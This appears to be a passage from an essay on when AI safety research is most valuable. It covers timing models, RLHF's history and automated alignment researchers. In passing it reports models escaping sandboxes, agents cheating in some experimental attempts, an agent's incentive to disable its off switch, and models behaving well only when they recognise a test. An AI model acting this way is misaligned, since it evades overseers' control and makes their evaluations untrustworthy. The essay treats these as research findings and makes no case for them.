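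This advice assumed there was plenty of time. Ord took his dates from a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers. He therefore expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. Twelve of those years have passed, and AI agents do part of the research at AI companies. With less time left, there is less growth to gain, and researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. So his reasoning favours specific research much more strongly in 2026 than it did in 2014.

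The growth Ord hoped for happened for a while. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* estimates that funding linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, grew by about 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, or more than sixfold. But Ord had also warned that rapid growth could make a movement more fragile, and one of the new funders was the foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

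### Preparing for AI that comes soon

Ord planned around a likely date, while Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, treated the date as uncertain. Only people working today can prepare for AI that comes soon, whereas many more people will have had time to prepare if it comes late. He also assumed diminishing returns, with each doubling of the total work on a problem of unknown difficulty adding about the same amount to the chance of solving it.

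Suppose each doubling adds five percentage points. There is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives in five years, after 100 researcher-years of safety work, and an 80% chance that it arrives in 25 years, after 2,000 researcher-years. A funder can pay for ten more researcher-years, aimed at one date or the other:

| Aimed at | Total work without the funder | Gain if AI arrives then | Chance that it does | Expected gain |
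|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival in 5 years | 100 | 0.69 points | 20% | 0.14 points |
| Arrival in 25 years | 2,000 | 0.04 points | 80% | 0.03 points |

Work aimed at the early date has nearly five times the expected value of work aimed at the later date, even though the early date is only a quarter as likely. It is the better choice as long as the chance of early arrival is above about 5%.

Cotton-Barratt counted AI within 20 years as "soon" and AI 20 to 70 years away as "later". With $S$ for the soon case and $L$ for the later one, his formula is

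$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

where $v$ is the value of extra work, $p$ the probability of the case, $n$ how relevant today's work will prove to be, and $r$ the total work the problem will eventually receive. He collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians give $0.22 \times 1.5 \times 10$, or about 3.3 in favour of the soon case.

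A second model assumes that work attracts more work, so adding 1% to a field today leaves it 1% larger from then on. This favours work on the later case, because the extra work has longer to multiply. The medians then give $0.22 \times 3$, or 0.66, which makes work on the later case about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to be between them.

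The estimates came from at most eight people and varied widely. Combining the lowest answers in the first model gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither case is several orders of magnitude more important than the other, and that people might be neglecting the case where AI comes soon. One reason they might neglect it is that someone who prepares for early AI will probably look foolish if it doesn't come.

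He defines "soon" as by 2035. The median estimate implied about an 18% chance of AI by then, assuming it came within 70 years. If his other numbers still hold, the second model switches to favouring the soon case once that chance rises above 25%. A figure above 25% looks reasonable given what AI agents could do by 2026, so both models probably now favour the soon case.

### The Collingridge dilemma

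Both analyses treat waiting mainly as a way to learn, but a technology can become harder to change in the meantime. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

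A simple model shows how the two sides combine. Suppose an AI design takes ten years to become permanent. Each year people learn another tenth of what they need to know about it, and lose a tenth of their power to change it. If they act after $t$ years, what they can achieve is

$$\frac{t}{10}\left(1 - \frac{t}{10}\right)$$

of what someone with full knowledge and full control could have achieved. The best time to act is after five years, but even then they achieve only a quarter.

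Collingridge thought people should keep their decisions easy to correct, which in this model would slow the loss of control. A hospital could follow his advice by keeping a small appointments office after handing most bookings to an AI agent. It could then stop using the agent if the agent proved dangerous.

### Which work can wait

Forethought applies similar reasoning to the order in which AI changes society. Only people alive before the first big change can influence it, so it makes sense for them to concentrate on that change and leave the others to people who come later, who will probably be more numerous, see the problems more clearly and have AI to help them. Once AI can do strategic research, it may do so much work on the later questions that anything people write about them today hardly matters.

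How much this should discourage early work depends on how likely the help is to arrive in time. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will do 100 times as much work on some question as people have done, and a 20% chance that it will add nothing. With Cotton-Barratt's diminishing returns, a year of work today keeps about

$$0.2 + \frac{0.8}{100} \approx 0.21$$

of the value it would have without the later help. A question five times as important as the alternatives would still be worth working on now.

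Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, disputes the conclusion that everyone should plan for the shortest timelines. It compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If the date is 2027, fewer people will have worked on the danger of AI taking control from humans, and the danger is probably greater. But preventing a takeover is worth more if the future is likely to go well afterwards, which also depends on the date.

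Two researchers separately estimated the chance of a near-best future if AI doesn't take over:

| Full automation by the end of | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

They think the main danger of an early date is that a handful of people seize power, and the main danger of a late one is that authoritarian governments have more influence.

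Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk of takeover by 2 percentage points in the 2027 world or by 1.5 points in the 2035 world. The first set of estimates slightly favours working on 2027 (0.42 against 0.41), while the second favours 2035 (0.102 against 0.088). According to the note, the numbers could easily have been different on another day, so these estimates are better evidence that the answer is unclear than that 2035 is the right target.

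Their advice depends on what people have to offer. Experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines, because funding can't produce new researchers by 2027. Funders should focus more on timelines around 2035, when more projects will be able to use large sums. People trying to improve the long-term future in other ways should think about even later dates.

A safer architecture is unlikely to be ready in time if transformative AI arrives on the shortest timeline. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, and a full-scale predictor would have to come after that. Work on Scientist AI is therefore largely a bet that transformative AI will take longer. A better test for deception, by contrast, could affect a company's next release.

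### What became of early work on containment and agent foundations

Early containment research identified a real danger but was less accurate about how it would arise. The oracle papers of 2012 focused mainly on the risk that a sealed machine would talk its gatekeeper into releasing it. Developers instead gave their models tools and internet access, and in the escapes reported by 2026, models got past software and network restrictions. Companies' isolated test environments come mostly from ordinary computer security. The nearest successor to the oracle papers is AI control, a field that tests whether monitoring and other safeguards would work against a model trying to defeat them. Most of that work began around 2023, when researchers had capable models to test.

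MIRI worked on agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal agent should reason and choose. In 2015 it studied the problem of an agent's off switch. An agent that scores 100 for finishing a drug trial and nothing for being turned off has a reason to disable the switch. If it also scores 100 for being turned off, it may try to get itself turned off. Adjusting the scores so that it neither gains nor loses by being turned off removes both incentives, but leaves it with no reason to keep the switch working.

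The following year MIRI published logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Neither result has visibly influenced how companies train frontier models. In 2024 MIRI prioritized policy and public communication over technical research because it doubted the research would succeed in time.

MIRI's researchers studied ideal agents because they couldn't know that the first powerful general systems would be language models, which looks like the nearsightedness Ord described. But Ord also allowed for early research that helps a field grow, and MIRI's work gave later researchers problems and vocabulary they still use. We can't tell how many of those researchers would have entered the field without it.

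### Training from human feedback

The early safety work with the clearest effect on AI products was a 2017 method developed by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. A person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and chooses the better one. A separate reward model learns to give each clip a score $r$ that predicts the person's choices:

$$\Pr(\text{the person prefers clip 1}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

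If the scores are 2 and 1, the person is expected to choose the first clip about 73% of the time. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the system to score well. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody knew how to describe in a formula.

Christiano wanted a version for language models by the first half of 2018, but his team finished its first one in 2019. OpenAI used the method in products in 2022, including ChatGPT, and every major developer later adopted it or something close to it. Going from the first paper to wide use therefore took about five years, which suggests that serial depth matters more than Ord's business examples indicated. A team starting in 2021 might have found it hard to catch up by hiring more people.

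*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) responds to critics who argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did harm by making AI more useful and profitable. Christiano replied that researchers need to try basic solutions before they can study where those solutions fail, and that more ambitious safety methods use the same components as RLHF. He also thought companies could have made their products nearly as good in other ways, such as by training models to imitate good answers. His "wild" guess was that his work from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

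A commenter answered that RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT alone had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano thought better underlying models and a convenient chat window explained more of ChatGPT's success than RLHF did. He accepted the $10 billion figure if total investment was $200–500 billion a year, and guessed that this much extra investment would bring powerful AI one or two weeks closer. The commenter thought this money did three to five times as much harm as ordinary AI investment, because more of it went directly towards general AI. Multiplying Christiano's guess by five gives at most ten weeks.

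Another objection is that if companies would have invented RLHF anyway, Christiano can't take credit for its benefits while dismissing its costs. He replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters. That is fair, but it applies to the costs too. The question is whether a few extra years of experience with RLHF helped safety researchers more than days or weeks of faster progress hurt them. The experience seems more valuable to me than a delay of a few days would have been, but the comparison is much closer if RLHF sped up progress by several months.

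Companies adopted RLHF because it improved their products, so they didn't have to give up performance for safety. Its adoption therefore doesn't show that safety researchers can choose which kind of AI comes first. RLHF also gave companies practice at using reinforcement learning on language models, a technique they later used to train agents. Christiano himself expected most effective safety work to happen once researchers had systems much closer to being dangerous.

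### Automated alignment researchers

By 2026, AI had begun to provide the help that Forethought expected. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes work published in April on whether language models could help align themselves. In a related experiment, Anthropic found that agents outperformed human researchers in studying how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

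*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten familiar faults in a small open model, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on the model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could see one another's results and improve on them for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method failed if it significantly damaged the small model's general abilities.

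For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the small model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, proposed 30 methods covering seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But each person had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts at each fault, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also note that picking the highest of so many noisy scores overstates how good that method is. If 150 methods were equally good and the scores had a random error of about two points, the top score would be about five points too high.

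Anthropic's summary makes the agents' lead over humans on deception look larger than it is. In its figures, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the humans closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people's methods. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version. The early version had already had some safety training, and the test didn't measure other faults.

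These results weaken the case for people to spend years now on small fixes for faults that already have good tests. Agents will soon be able to do much of that work cheaply, though somebody has to watch them, since 39 of their 1,601 attempts involved cheating. The results apply much less to work that has no score to improve. Chen and colleagues warn that nobody can test for undiscovered faults, and that some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

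A new architecture is hard to hand over to AI agents for a similar reason. An agent can learn quickly if it can try an idea every half hour, but not if each attempt takes months of training. Agents could still help with parts of Scientist AI, such as checking whether its labelling program labels a company's claims as facts. People would first have to write a test for that, so building good tests now makes later AI labour more useful.

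### Separate windows for designs, norms and measurements

The window for choosing an architecture closes as companies improve one design and build around it. OpenAI's use of looped layers in Astra suggests that developers will still change an architecture to gain performance. Researchers could track whether a safer design is falling behind by training small versions of it and of a standard agent every year. If the safer one needed 20% more computing power to match the agent in 2026 and three times as much in 2029, the window would be closing. It would have closed if companies rejected a design that was equally capable and no more expensive to run because their data, staff and customers' software depended on the old one. Rejecting a design that performs badly wouldn't show this, since companies might have rejected it at any time.

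Norms can come earlier because they don't need a finished alternative. Geneticists agreed on rules at Asilomar within about two years of developing the method that made them urgent, before companies had products to protect. A norm of keeping AI reasoning readable becomes harder to agree on once a successful product breaks it. It is probably too late to establish the norm if several leading companies break it openly and neither customers nor regulators respond. An accident could make agreement possible again, as Three Mile Island did for some reactor rules.

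Some measurements have to be made early. Researchers can test an old model years later if its developer has kept it, but they can't record how a hospital made decisions before it used agents once that period has passed. Tests also become less useful if models learn to recognise them. A clear warning would be a model that behaves well in a test but badly when researchers remove the clues that it is being tested. If researchers could no longer build tests without such clues, they could learn little about a model from a good score, and automated researchers would have no reliable score to improve.
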